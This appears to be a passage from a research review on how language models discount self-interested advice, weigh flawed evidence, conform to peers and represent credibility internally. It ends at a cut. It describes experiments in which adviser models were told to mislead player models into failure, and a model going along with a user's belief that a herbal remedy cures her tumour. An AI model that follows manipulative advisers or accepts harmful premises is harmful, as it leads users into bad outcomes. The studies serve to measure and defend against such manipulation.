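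### How a rational listener discounts advice

The benchmark applies Bayes' rule, using the speaker's motives to calculate how likely he is to recommend a good option and how likely he is to recommend a bad one. It assumes that the speaker cares about a mixture of two rewards,

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward,

where λ is the speaker's benevolence. A speaker with a λ of 1 cares only about the listener, and one with a λ of 0 cares only about himself. He expects the listener to take his words at face value, and he chooses what to say with probability

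P(statement) ∝ exp(β × expected joint reward after the statement).

The higher β is, the more reliably the speaker picks the statement that serves his aims. A vigilant listener knows all this and uses it to infer the quality of the option from his statement. If she is unsure about his benevolence or his payment, she averages over the possibilities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone recommends a credit card that is equally likely to be better or worse for you than the alternatives. A better card is worth 1 to you and a worse one −1. He earns a referral bonus worth 1 to him if you sign up, and neither of you gains or loses anything if he says nothing. Let β be 3. For a stranger with a λ of 0.2, recommending a good card has a joint reward of 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, and recommending a bad one has a joint reward of −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6. He would recommend a good card 95% of the time and a bad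 one 86% of the time, so his recommendation raises the probability that the card is good from 50% to only 53%. The table compares him with a close friend.

| Speaker | Benevolence (λ) | Probability the card is good, no bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 0.2 | 65% | 53% |
| Close friend | 0.8 | 92% | 87% |

Both speakers know exactly how good the card is, so the differences come entirely from their motives.

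### Advice and spied answers

Wu and colleagues first tested whether models treat deliberate advice differently from information the source did not mean to share. Two copies of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contained. The second copy saw a harder picture with the same answer. After its first guess, the second copy received either a number the first had offered as advice or the first copy's own answer, which it had supposedly seen by spying. The prompt included a warning that advice did not have to be honest.

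Both models moved further towards spied answers than towards advice. People in an earlier version of the experiment did too, moving 37% of the way towards spied answers and 34% towards advice. The models also moved further when the players shared their winnings than when they competed, and the difference was larger than in people.

With chain-of-thought prompting, the models moved even further, covering more than 60% of the distance in three of four cases. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning can amplify trust in others. But moving that far may have been sensible, because the models' first guesses were right only 16% to 43% of the time and the other player had seen a clearer picture. The comparison is also an imperfect test of motives. The first player could lie when giving advice, so some of the advised numbers may simply have looked less plausible than the spied ones.

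### Paid recommendations

The second experiment varied the speaker's relationship to the listener and the size of the payment. In one scenario, a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommended a credit card and would earn $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the listener signed up. In another, a drug company had paid a doctor up to $10,000 for prescribing its drug, and the doctor could be anyone from someone found online to the listener's mother. A third involved estate agents with commissions of 1% to 20%. The model rated the quality of the card, drug or house for all 16 combinations of speaker and payment. In separate conversations, it rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how much each payment would matter to the speaker.

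Wu and colleagues put these last two ratings into the benchmark and compared its predictions with the model's quality ratings. They also compared the model's quality ratings with people's. The table shows both correlations for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Correlation with the benchmark | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
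| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The first four models combined trust and incentives much as the benchmark prescribes. The three smaller models, with three to eight billion parameters, correlated with the benchmark at between 0.29 and 0.61. The reasoning models at the bottom of the table did worse than the first four, especially when advising a user rather than deciding for themselves. DeepSeek-R1's correlation fell from 0.79 to −0.14 when the prompt was written from a user's point of view. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models may be poorly prepared for tasks that involve self-interested sources. These are early reasoning models, though. The researchers also sampled them only ten times per condition, compared with at least 40 for the others, so noise may explain part of the gap.

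High correlations don't show that the models discounted the advice by the right amount. A model that lowered its rating by two points for a $1,000 bonus could have the same correlation as one that lowered it by 40. The benchmark also uses the model's own ratings as inputs, so a model that greatly overestimates how much strangers care about it could still fit perfectly. Finally, each model rated all 16 combinations in one conversation in which only the speaker and the payment changed, which makes it obvious that motives matter.

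### Sponsored videos

Real advertising contains much more information, and the payment is rarely stated. For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues collected sponsor messages from 300 randomly chosen YouTube videos and had GPT-4o replace the brand names with generic descriptions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then rated the quality of each product, the value of the deal to the channel, and how much the channel's owner cared about viewers.

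The correlation with the benchmark almost disappeared, ranging from −0.01 to 0.19 across 12 combinations of model and prompt. Wu and colleagues think the extra material partly distracts models from the speaker's motives. In support, they found higher correlations for the shortest quarter of the messages than for the longest in ten of 12 comparisons. In the other two, both correlations were zero to at least 14 decimal places. Real data almost never produce such a result, so the fitting may have failed.

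Distraction is probably only part of the explanation. In the credit card scenario, the bonus ranged from nothing to $1,000, but every YouTube channel had a sponsor. If a model gives most channels similar ratings for trust and incentives, those ratings can't explain much of the variation in product quality. The benchmark also ignores the messages' descriptions of the products, which a sensible reader would use. Wu and colleagues didn't test people on the videos, so nobody knows whether people would fit the benchmark better.

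They then added a sentence to the prompt that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives in recommending the product. This steering prompt raised all 12 correlations, eight of them significantly. The largest increase was in GPT-4o, from −0.01 to 0.31. Two other prompts, which asked about the speaker's goals or possible bias, generally helped GPT-4o less. But even the best result was far below those for the simple scenarios. The improvement shows only that the models' ratings became more consistent with each other. There was no independent measure of the products' quality, so the steered ratings may not have been more accurate.

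### Advisers during a task

Rating a credit card has no consequences for a model. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task they could fail, the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes across a grid onto target squares but can't pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. One model played, with twice as many moves as the shortest solution needed, while another gave advice. The adviser had the correct solution and was told either to help the player or to mislead it, by wasting its moves or leading it into a dead end. Five models took turns in both roles on ten puzzles.

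The players solved an average of 72% of the puzzles alone, 88% with a helpful adviser and 37% with a harmful one. In another condition, the prompt included a warning that the harmful adviser might be trying to mislead the player. Without this warning, players were told only that the advice might or might not be useful.

Robinson and colleagues scored vigilance by counting the games in which a player followed good advice or resisted bad advice, subtracting those in which it did the opposite, and dividing by the total. They left out games where the adviser got the outcome it wanted but the player would have had the same outcome without the advice. The score runs from −1 to 1.

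| Player | Solved alone | Vigilance, no warning | Vigilance, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | −0.42 | −0.06 |

Skill at the puzzles did not predict vigilance. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast both solved nearly every puzzle alone, but GPT-5 had the highest vigilance score and Grok 4 Fast the lowest. Five models are too few to rule out a relationship, but Grok's result shows that a model can be very good at a task alone and still fail when given harmful advice. When models resisted harmful advice, they generated more text than when they solved the same puzzle alone, and when they followed it, they generated less, so resisting seems to take extra reasoning.

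GPT-5's high score is harder to interpret because it solved every puzzle without advice. Helpful advice couldn't improve its results, so it would have scored a perfect 1 by ignoring every message, even though Robinson and colleagues designed the measure to prevent a model from doing well that way. Its score may reflect confidence in its own plan more than any judgment about the adviser. Claude Sonnet 4 also sometimes gave correct hints despite its instructions, so the harmful advisers weren't equally harmful.

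A later version of the study used six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, and three more practical tasks. The models had to find a safe download among websites that carried viruses, choose which of four code changes to accept, or pick the best deal among online listings. They succeeded in 71.2% of cases on average without an adviser, and the table shows their success rates with one.

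| Protection | Harmful adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The vigilance harness is a procedure that relies on the model's own estimates of how good the possible actions are. When Robinson and colleagues asked for these estimates separately, every model rated the actions a harmful adviser would recommend well below those a helpful adviser would recommend. The models could tell good actions from bad ones but often didn't use this ability when an adviser was persuading them. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap between identifying the more accurate observer and relying on her.

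Both forms of protection also made models worse at using good advice. With the harness, a helpful adviser improved success by less than three percentage points over having no adviser. If half the advisers were harmful, models would succeed in about 61% of cases with no protection, 62% with the warning and 70% with the harness, compared with 71% with no adviser. The harness therefore protects models mainly by making advice matter less. It also depends on good estimates. In Sokoban, where the newer models were worse at recognizing bad moves, the warning worked better than the harness against harmful advisers.

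### Going along with a user's assumptions

Models also leave harmful beliefs unchallenged when nobody is trying to mislead them. Suppose a user asks which tea goes best with the herbal remedy she says is curing her tumour, and the model recommends one without questioning her dangerous belief that the remedy works. She is sincere and has nothing to gain from deceiving the model, so considering her incentives would not reveal the problem.

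Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) explain such failures as conversational accommodation. People often accept what a speaker takes for granted to keep the conversation going, without necessarily believing it. If a colleague says she has to pick up her sister, nobody asks her to prove that she has one. The tea question takes the cure for granted in the same way, and a model that answers it may be following this convention.

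Accommodation differs from a failure to detect that a claim or its source is doubtful. A model that fails to detect the error should also do badly when someone asks it directly whether the remedy cures tumours. One that accommodates the user may answer that question correctly and still recommend a tea. It should also challenge the belief more often when the user asserts it as her main point than when she mentions it in passing. Better knowledge of medicine or of sources would help a model that can't detect the error, while a model that accommodates needs a cue to question what the user has assumed.

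## Do models judge the quality of evidence or its appearance?

Language models respond strongly to whether a text is relevant and reads like competent analysis, but much less to whether its evidence is sound. They can often find a serious flaw when asked to look for one, but often give the same flawed evidence nearly full weight when it comes from one of several sources.

### Relevance and signs of rigour

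In an early study of this problem, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) used real web pages. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on which websites disagree, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and searched Google for both answers to find the pages. GPT-4 and Claude Instant then labelled the answer each page supported, and the researchers kept only the pages on which the labels matched. They called the dataset ConflictingQA. The version they used for Llama 2 has 238 questions and 2,208 passages, which average 365 words.

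Each of five models read pairs of passages, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and had to answer using only the two passages in each pair. A passage's win-rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that the passage supported. Each passage was paired with at least five opposing passages, and the models saw each pair in both orders.

Wan and colleagues then edited the "yes" passages to find out what changed how often the passages won. Six edits changed the style or added detail that might make a text more credible to people, such as scientific references or a more objective tone. Four edits made the passage more relevant to the question. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, the relevance edits raised win-rates substantially, while the other edits generally made no difference or lowered them.

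The most convincing of these results comes from an edit that only added an opening sentence stating which question the passage was about. That sentence contains no evidence, so it shouldn't have made the passage more persuasive. The other relevance edits are harder to interpret. One added a sentence that made the passage's answer obvious, so the models may have responded to a clearer claim rather than to greater relevance.

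Wan and colleagues conclude that models largely ignore features that people find important, but this isn't necessarily a mistake. A model added the scientific references after being told not to change the underlying content, so a reader who trusted the page more because of them would have been responding to its appearance. Some edits may also have weakened the argument. For example, one page's claim that a landline was "probably more secure than a cell phone" became, in the objective version, a claim that landlines "may offer more secure communication". The experiment shows that models rely too much on relevance, but it doesn't test whether they recognize good evidence.

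Relevance can also be a sensible criterion. When the question was whether coral snakes live in Africa, one passage described the African species and the other listed places in the southern United States. Both passages can be true, but only the first answers the question.

Later studies tested more directly whether models judge the quality of evidence. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) gave 24 models the same medical studies expert reviewers had used. The models were no more sceptical of studies with design flaws, and even frontier models failed to match the reviewers' conclusions in at least 37% of cases. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) found that, without information about the publishers, models treated all retrieved documents as equally valid. Adding background on each publisher generally helped, but some models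 benefited much less than others.

### Confidence in different kinds of evidence

Weak evidence may lower a model's confidence without changing its answer, so it is useful to measure both. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o questions with several kinds of supporting text. One kind gave the right answer but based it on luck, such as a guess or a vague memory. The table shows GPT-3.5's responses to science questions.

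| Text supplied | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% |
| Correct explanation | 94.3% | 84.1% |
| Right answer reached by luck | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| Correct explanation plus false sentences | 94.5% | 84.7% |
| False explanation | 82.7% | 57.2% |
| Explanation of something else | 71.4% | 53.0% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models don't account for the unreliability of a lucky guess. Two of their measures support this, because the probability of the model's answer and its consistency across repeated samples both rose slightly after the model read a lucky guess. But the models' stated confidence seems to reflect this unreliability better. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, it was slightly lower after a lucky guess than with no text, and in most of them it was well below its level after a correct explanation. Using the guess was also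 reasonable, since even a vague memory is some evidence.

On maths problems, false explanations reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 7.8% to 2.3% but raised its stated confidence from 74% to 93%. Adding false sentences to a correct explanation of a science question did not lower its confidence.

In a second experiment, every text contained the right answer, but some had better credentials. A text might cite a reputable source or an anonymous post, or describe a controlled experiment or an eyewitness account. Both models stated more confidence after reading the version with better credentials. Their accuracy didn't always increase too, and it was lower after the more reputable sources and the more detailed texts.

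Signs of quality can influence a model's confidence, even though similar signs did little to change which web page a model followed. The difference may come from the task, because Kim and colleagues supplied one text at a time, while Wan and colleagues made the model choose between two pages. Neither study shows that models can tell rigorous evidence from text that only looks rigorous. A language model wrote the texts for the confidence experiment, so the controlled experiments and eyewitnesses in them were both invented.

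### One impossible number among four sources

To separate real rigour from the appearance of rigour, Pradhan and Goley changed a statistic from possible to impossible and left the description of the method the same. The models they tested read a workplace message thread in which four sources gave conflicting figures, then gave their own best estimate. In one scenario, an investment firm discusses a company's customer retention rate. The sources are a senior partner, a bank, one of the company's customers and the firm's analyst. The other two scenarios concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

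Only the analyst's message changes in presentation. In the investment scenario, the six versions are as follows.

| Version | What the analyst reports besides the estimate of 75% |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | A "churn model" and no details |
| Suitable method | 18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts, with a correction for comparing several customer groups |
| Suitable method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78% |
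| Suitable method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97% to 75.03% and a tiny p-value |
| Unsuitable method | Technical jargon that doesn't fit the task |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | The same jargon, with a measure of how well the model fits |

Sampling error makes the fourth version impossible. If 75% of 2,400 customers stay, the standard error of that percentage is

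√(0.75 × 0.25/2,400) ≈ 0.0088,

or 0.88 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, a width of 3.5 points. The analyst's interval is 0.06 points wide, which is 58 times too narrow. The width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an interval this narrow would require about 8 million customers. The valid interval is wider than 3.5 points, which is possible because correcting for several comparisons widens an interval.

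Spotting the flaws in the other scenarios requires more specialized knowledge. The disease analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, although such noisy measurements can't correlate above about 0.75. The advertising analyst compares 14 regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two equal groups, so a test that compares all of these divisions can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. But the message doesn't specify that the analyst used such a test, so a model could reasonably miss this flaw.

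Pradhan and Goley tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 32B, OLMo 3.1 32B Think and GPT-5.4. They first showed each model the analyst's claim alone and asked for a statistical review. All six models criticized every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. The models named the impossible interval in at least 95% of reviews. Five models named the impossible correlation in 75% to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. No model named the advertising flaw in more than 23% of reviews.

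### How much the impossible number counts

In the thread, the analyst's presentation made a large difference when all the other sources disagreed. Valid statistics and a suitable method raised the Source Preference Index by an average of 0.445 over a bare claim, ranging from 0.24 in Qwen to 0.67 in OLMo. Part of this increase came from the method alone and part from adding the statistics. Adding impossible statistics instead produced about 74% of the gain from adding valid ones. Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader would give impossible statistics no more credit than no statistics. Even that standard is lenient, because an impossible interval suggests the analyst made an error or invented the number.

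Jargon that didn't fit the task had almost no effect on the estimates, so the models don't simply follow technical language. They may have detected that the method was unsuitable, or the jargon may have had little effect because most versions containing it lacked concrete details about the data.

Results probably vary widely between scenarios around the 74% average. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, which would be 25% if all four had equal weight. This measure combines cases with different amounts of agreement, so it isn't directly comparable with the index. The table shows the share in percent for two scenarios when the analyst described a suitable method with no statistics, valid statistics or impossible ones.

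| Model | Retention: none | Valid | Impossible | Disease: none | Valid | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 | 72 | 60 | 74 | 75 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 66 | 44 | 76 | 84 | 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 48 | 43 | 51 | 62 | 68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33 | 44 | 40 | 55 | 63 | 65 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 35 | 65 | 51 | 74 | 90 | 95 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 62 | 46 | 61 | 69 | 76 |

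In the retention scenario, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the impossible interval almost exactly as much weight as no statistics. Averaged over the six models, the interval added only about 30% as much influence as valid statistics did. These models therefore discounted the statistic with the most obvious flaw, but they didn't trust the analyst less for reporting it.

The disease scenario is much stronger evidence for Pradhan and Goley's conclusion. All six models gave the impossible correlation more weight than the valid one, although five of them usually identified the flaw when they reviewed the claim alone. In the thread, the models seem to have treated a correlation of 0.97 as better evidence than one of 0.71 because it was higher.

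Compared with the review, the thread adds other sources and replaces a request to find statistical problems with a request for an estimate. The results show that models don't spontaneously use an ability they have, but we can't tell from them whether the other sources or the different request is responsible.

### Anchoring and doubts in the reasoning

To check that the models weren't just anchoring on a precise number, Pradhan and Goley also asked them which source they would rely on most. The models chose the analyst in 76% to 100% of cases when the analyst gave impossible statistics, compared with 7% to 36% when the analyst made a bare claim. When asked which source they trusted least, the models named the analyst in at most 10% of cases.

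These results make anchoring an unlikely explanation for the analyst's influence as a whole. But they compare a bare claim with a message that adds both a suitable method and impossible numbers, and most of the influence seems to come from the method. In the retention scenario, Opus chose the analyst 94% of the time when the message described the method without statistics, but only 52% of the time when it included the impossible interval. Opus named the analyst as the least trustworthy source in 31% of cases. Being asked about credibility may have led Opus to check the number.

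Some models also expressed doubts in their reasoning. In one case, the analyst put retention at 49%, while the other sources averaged about 82%. Sonnet called the interval "suspicious" but still gave the analysis significant weight and planned to estimate 52% to 55%. That estimate would give an index between 0.82 and 0.91, so the doubt had little effect.

Such doubts were fairly rare. A classifier model read the reasoning of five models (GPT-5.4's was not available) and found that they questioned the interval in 12% to 29% of retention cases, and the statistics in at most 6.3% of cases in the other scenarios. In the retention cases where they questioned the interval, Sonnet still endorsed the analyst 48% of the time, Opus 65% and Haiku 77%. These figures are approximate, because the classifier agreed only moderately with a human about which passages questioned a source.

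Pradhan and Goley also varied whether the thread disclosed conflicts of interest. Disclosure changed the index by only 0.018 on average, about a twenty-fifth of the effect of presentation. This is weak evidence that models ignore motives, because some of the disclosures weren't really conflicts. One was that the disease analyst's model had correctly predicted an earlier surge, which is a reason to trust it.

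### When other sources agree

The analyst's presentation mattered most when nobody else supported the estimate, and its effect fell almost to zero when two of the other three sources gave similar figures. Pradhan and Goley consider this dangerous, because someone spreading an unsupported false claim could gain the most from making it look rigorous. A more innocent explanation is that a reader has less need to rely on the analyst's methods when several sources already support a figure. The models' mistake is that they don't check the numbers when those methods are the main reason to believe a claim.

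The effect of agreement is hard to measure because agreement also narrows the gap between the analyst's figure and the mean of the others, and the index is unstable when that gap is small. Suppose the analyst reports 75%. The table uses numbers from the retention scenario to show what happens as more of the other sources give high figures.

| Sources that agree with the analyst | Other sources | Their mean | Gap to the analyst | Index change if the answer rises by 2 points |
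|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45, 48, 45 | 46.0 | 29.0 | 0.07 |
| One | 85, 48, 45 | 59.3 | 15.7 | 0.13 |
| Two | 85, 82, 45 | 70.7 | 4.3 | 0.46 |

The same two-point change looks nearly seven times larger in the last row than in the first. Pradhan and Goley therefore draw their main conclusions by comparing presentations within one level of agreement, where the gap stays the same. They use differences between levels only to describe the general pattern. They caution that the results may not hold in less structured settings, because every thread had the same four-source structure.

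Agreement is itself a powerful cue. Bajaj and Tiganj connect it to Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people often repeated a group's wrong answer about the length of a line. Psychologists distinguish between treating other people's answers as evidence and feeling pressure to agree. People conform more as the group grows, but the effect often levels off.

Current models show a similar pattern. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on choices between words for a sentence. The models shifted further towards a word as the number of other participants choosing it rose from one to five, but hardly any further from five to ten. The word's plausibility mattered much more than the size of the group. In one type of question, where neither word was among the model's own preferences,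 ten participants shifted choices by 43 percentage points. When one of the words was very far from what the model would have said, no model shifted by more than 2 points.

Smaller models seem to rely more on counting how many peers agree. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) showed models answers from seven peers and varied how many opposed the wrong answer. The table shows how often models went along with the wrong answer.

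| Peers opposing the wrong answer | Up to 4 billion parameters | 7 to 14 billion | 27 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

In people, one ally is often enough to stop someone from going along with a majority. The large models conformed less with each additional ally, but the smaller ones mostly kept giving the majority's wrong answer until that majority was nearly gone. Counting peers isn't a bad rule if they are independent and equally reliable, but it fails when they share a mistake.

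Unanimous peers can be very persuasive when a model has to answer without a list of options. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that, across 23 open-weight models, peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer got models to abandon 22.8% of their correct answers on multiple-choice questions and 71.0% on factual questions without options. Part of this difference is reasonable, because independent peers are much less likely to make the same mistake when there are no options to choose from.

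That argument depends on the peers being independent, and language models often make the same mistakes. Kawada and Kellis conclude that combining reports reliably requires knowing where each one came from and how they depend on each other, in addition to the sources' labels and confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that some models can use this information when the prompt says whether observers looked separately. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares models' answers with the exact Bayesian probability when several reports share a source, to measure how much the models overcount.

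## Where is credibility represented inside a model, and does it affect the answer?

Open-weight models contain internal signals that track how credible a source seems, and changing some of these signals changes the models' answers. There is much less evidence of a general signal for whether a source's numbers are valid. This evidence comes from interpretability research, which examines a model's internal calculations as well as its replies.

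A model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. It updates these numbers in a series of layers (Qwen3 32B has 64). In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP processes each token separately. The numbers at a particular token and layer are called activations. The model computes its next token from the activations at the last position, so information about a source has to reach that position to affect the answer.

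### Reading credibility with a probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of a model's activations. Pradhan and Goley trained probes on Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B, using the workplace threads in which an analyst's statistics could be valid or impossible. One probe separated suitable methods from unsuitable ones, and another separated valid statistics from impossible ones when the method description was the same. Both used the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

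The AUC measures how well a probe separates two groups of prompts. It is the probability that the probe correctly ranks a pair of prompts picked at random, one from each group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe always ranks the pair the wrong way round.

Pradhan and Goley trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, because a probe tested on its own training scenario might reach a high AUC just by detecting a phrase that appears only in messages with a suitable method. For example, they trained a probe on customer retention and tested it on disease prevalence. The table shows the average AUC over all six training and test pairs at layer 8, where the probe for methods did best.

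| What the probe separates | Qwen3 32B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and unsuitable methods | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Messages with and without statistics (suitable method) | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Valid and impossible statistics | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Both models therefore represent the difference between suitable and unsuitable methods in a similar way across subjects. The probe for valid statistics performed close to chance, with an AUC of at most 0.60 at any layer.

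The first probe might have detected something simpler than the method. Messages with an unsuitable method were shorter, and removing the part of OLMo's activations that tracked length lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.79, so length explains some of the result. The amount of jargon explains very little, since the AUC was still 0.93 in Qwen and 0.89 in OLMo after a similar correction. A more serious limit is that each scenario had only a few wordings of the analyst's message, so the many prompts contained only a handful of different descriptions of a method.

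### Does the signal for valid numbers disappear?

Models often pointed out the impossible statistics when they reviewed the analyst's claim alone, so Pradhan and Goley also trained probes on claims shown this way. On the isolated claims, the probes for valid statistics transferred between scenarios with an average score of 0.87 in Qwen and 0.88 in OLMo, compared with 0.52 and 0.56 in the threads. Pradhan and Goley conclude that models represent whether statistics are valid but suppress this signal when they combine several sources.

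The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the scores. The score counts an AUC of 0 as 1, because a probe that is always wrong still separates the two groups. In both models, probes trained on the disease scenario had an AUC of 0 in the other two scenarios, so they ranked every impossible statistic as more valid than every valid one. With ordinary AUCs, the averages would be only about 0.40 and 0.46. Even in isolation, the probes did not find a general signal of validity. They probably found features of the particular numbers, such as how many digits they had.

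Some information about the statistics still reached the end of the prompt in the threads. When Pradhan and Goley trained and tested a probe on OLMo's retention threads alone, it separated valid from impossible intervals with an AUC of 0.995, although it may have detected the tiny p-value that accompanied the impossible interval.

A more flexible, nonlinear probe found no general signal of validity in the threads either. But a failed probe doesn't prove that information is absent, since the information could be at another token or in a form the probe can't detect.

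### A text that readers trust

A probe's labels also affect what it detects. In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) trained probes on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using 1,400 first-person accounts of consumer experiences that human readers had rated for trustworthiness. Each probe used the output of one attention head to predict whether a text was rated high or low.

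The best probe was right 66.5% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, 61.8% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 66.9% in Mistral 7B. Each figure is the best result from many heads, which makes it less impressive. If a thousand independent probes guessed at random on 280 test texts, half rated high and half rated low, the best would be right about 60% of the time. The result for Qwen is therefore weak evidence, and the other two are somewhat stronger.

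The study concerns how trustworthy a text seems to human readers. It doesn't test whether the models themselves rely on a source, because they never had to use these texts to answer a question. Yeo and colleagues also found that probes could detect fairness, certainty and joy in the same texts, so a probe for trustworthiness might partly detect whether the writer was a satisfied customer.

### A perfect probe that read the name

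*Brand-as-Memory* tested how Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, judges news outlets. The study gave the model screenshots of six neutral articles under the names of eight outlets and asked whether each screenshot showed a credible news source. It measured credibility as the log-odds of "yes" over "no". The average ranged from 6.32 for the *New York Times* to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*. The ranking of the outlets correlated at 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources.

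A probe could separate the four more credible outlets from the four less credible ones with perfect accuracy at every layer, including the first. This may not show that the model represents credibility, because with only eight outlets, a probe can learn which names belong to which group. Perfect accuracy at the first layer is also suspicious, since the model has hardly begun to process the image there.

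A control task checks whether a probe is only recognizing the outlets, by giving them random labels. For example, it might group the *New York Times* with the *Sun* and the BBC with the *Enquirer*. Credibility can't help a probe learn these groups, so any success must come from recognizing the outlets. Probes averaged 64% accuracy on random labels, where guessing would give 50%. The perfect score was therefore not evidence that a layer represented credibility.

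Recognizing names may not explain the whole score, since the real groups were easier to learn than the random ones. But a probe could have separated the real groups by page layout rather than credibility, because the more credible outlets appeared in a broadsheet layout and the less credible ones in a tabloid layout.

*Brand-as-Memory* then used a harder test, in which the probe had to predict the credibility score of an outlet that was not in its training data. Memorizing the names of the other seven outlets doesn't help much with this. The probe did best at layer 19, where it explained 79% of the variation in scores. This is better evidence that the model represents credibility, although eight outlets is a very small sample. The test doesn't show that the representation affects the answer.

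### Moving activations between prompts

To test whether activations affect the answer, researchers have to change them. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see how far the answer changes. *Brand-as-Memory* copied activations from screenshots of the *Daily Mail* into runs with the *Enquirer*, which had the same layout and the same articles. The size of the effect is

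transfer = (patched score − *Enquirer* score)/(*Daily Mail* score − *Enquirer* score).

A transfer of 0% means that the copied activations made no difference, and 100% means that they raised the *Enquirer*'s score to the *Daily Mail*'s. Transfer was 5% at layer 18, 37% at layer 19, 54% at layer 20 and 85% at layer 21. The *Enquirer*'s average score was −4.59 and the *Daily Mail*'s was 1.48, so a transfer of 85% raises the *Enquirer* to about 0.6, which counts as credible. In InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, the effect also began about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

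These results show that the activations at the last position carry the outlet's effect by layer 21. *Brand-as-Memory* concludes that the model forms its credibility judgment in layers 19 to 21, but it patched only the last position. The model might have judged the outlet much earlier, at the tokens of its name, and moved the result to the last position only in layers 19 to 21. Patching the last position at the final layer was bound to transfer the full effect, because the model computes its answer from those activations alone.

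### Tracing the analyst's influence

Causal tracing, a related method, first damages part of the prompt and then repairs the activations one layer at a time. Pradhan and Goley added random noise to the tokens in which the analyst described the method and statistics. They then restored the original activations at selected tokens in a single layer and measured how much of the original answer returned:

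recovery = (restored answer − damaged answer)/(original answer − damaged answer).

The "answer" here is the average first digit of the estimate, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the noise lowers it from 7 to 5 and restoring one layer brings it back to 6.5, the recovery is 75%.

In Qwen, restoring the analyst's words had the largest effect in the lower layers. From around layer 50, restoring the last position had more effect, so the information had apparently moved there. The curves were almost the same for valid and impossible statistics, which Pradhan and Goley interpret as evidence that the model doesn't distinguish between them. But the formula divides by the total effect of the noise, so two messages with different amounts of influence could have the same curve. The curves show that both kinds of message influence the model by a similar route, but the estimates are better evidence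 of how much influence each has.

When other sources agreed with the analyst, the causal importance of the analyst's words inside the model also fell, by a factor of 7.7 in Qwen and 3.4 in OLMo. Pradhan and Goley describe agreement as a gate that weakens the signal from the analyst's presentation. But as with the models' estimates, the presentation may simply matter less when other sources already support a similar figure.

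Noise can also put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, where it may behave unusually. Pradhan and Goley made the models answer without reasoning. OLMo's training had not prepared it for this, which may explain why its results were weaker.

### Adding up the components

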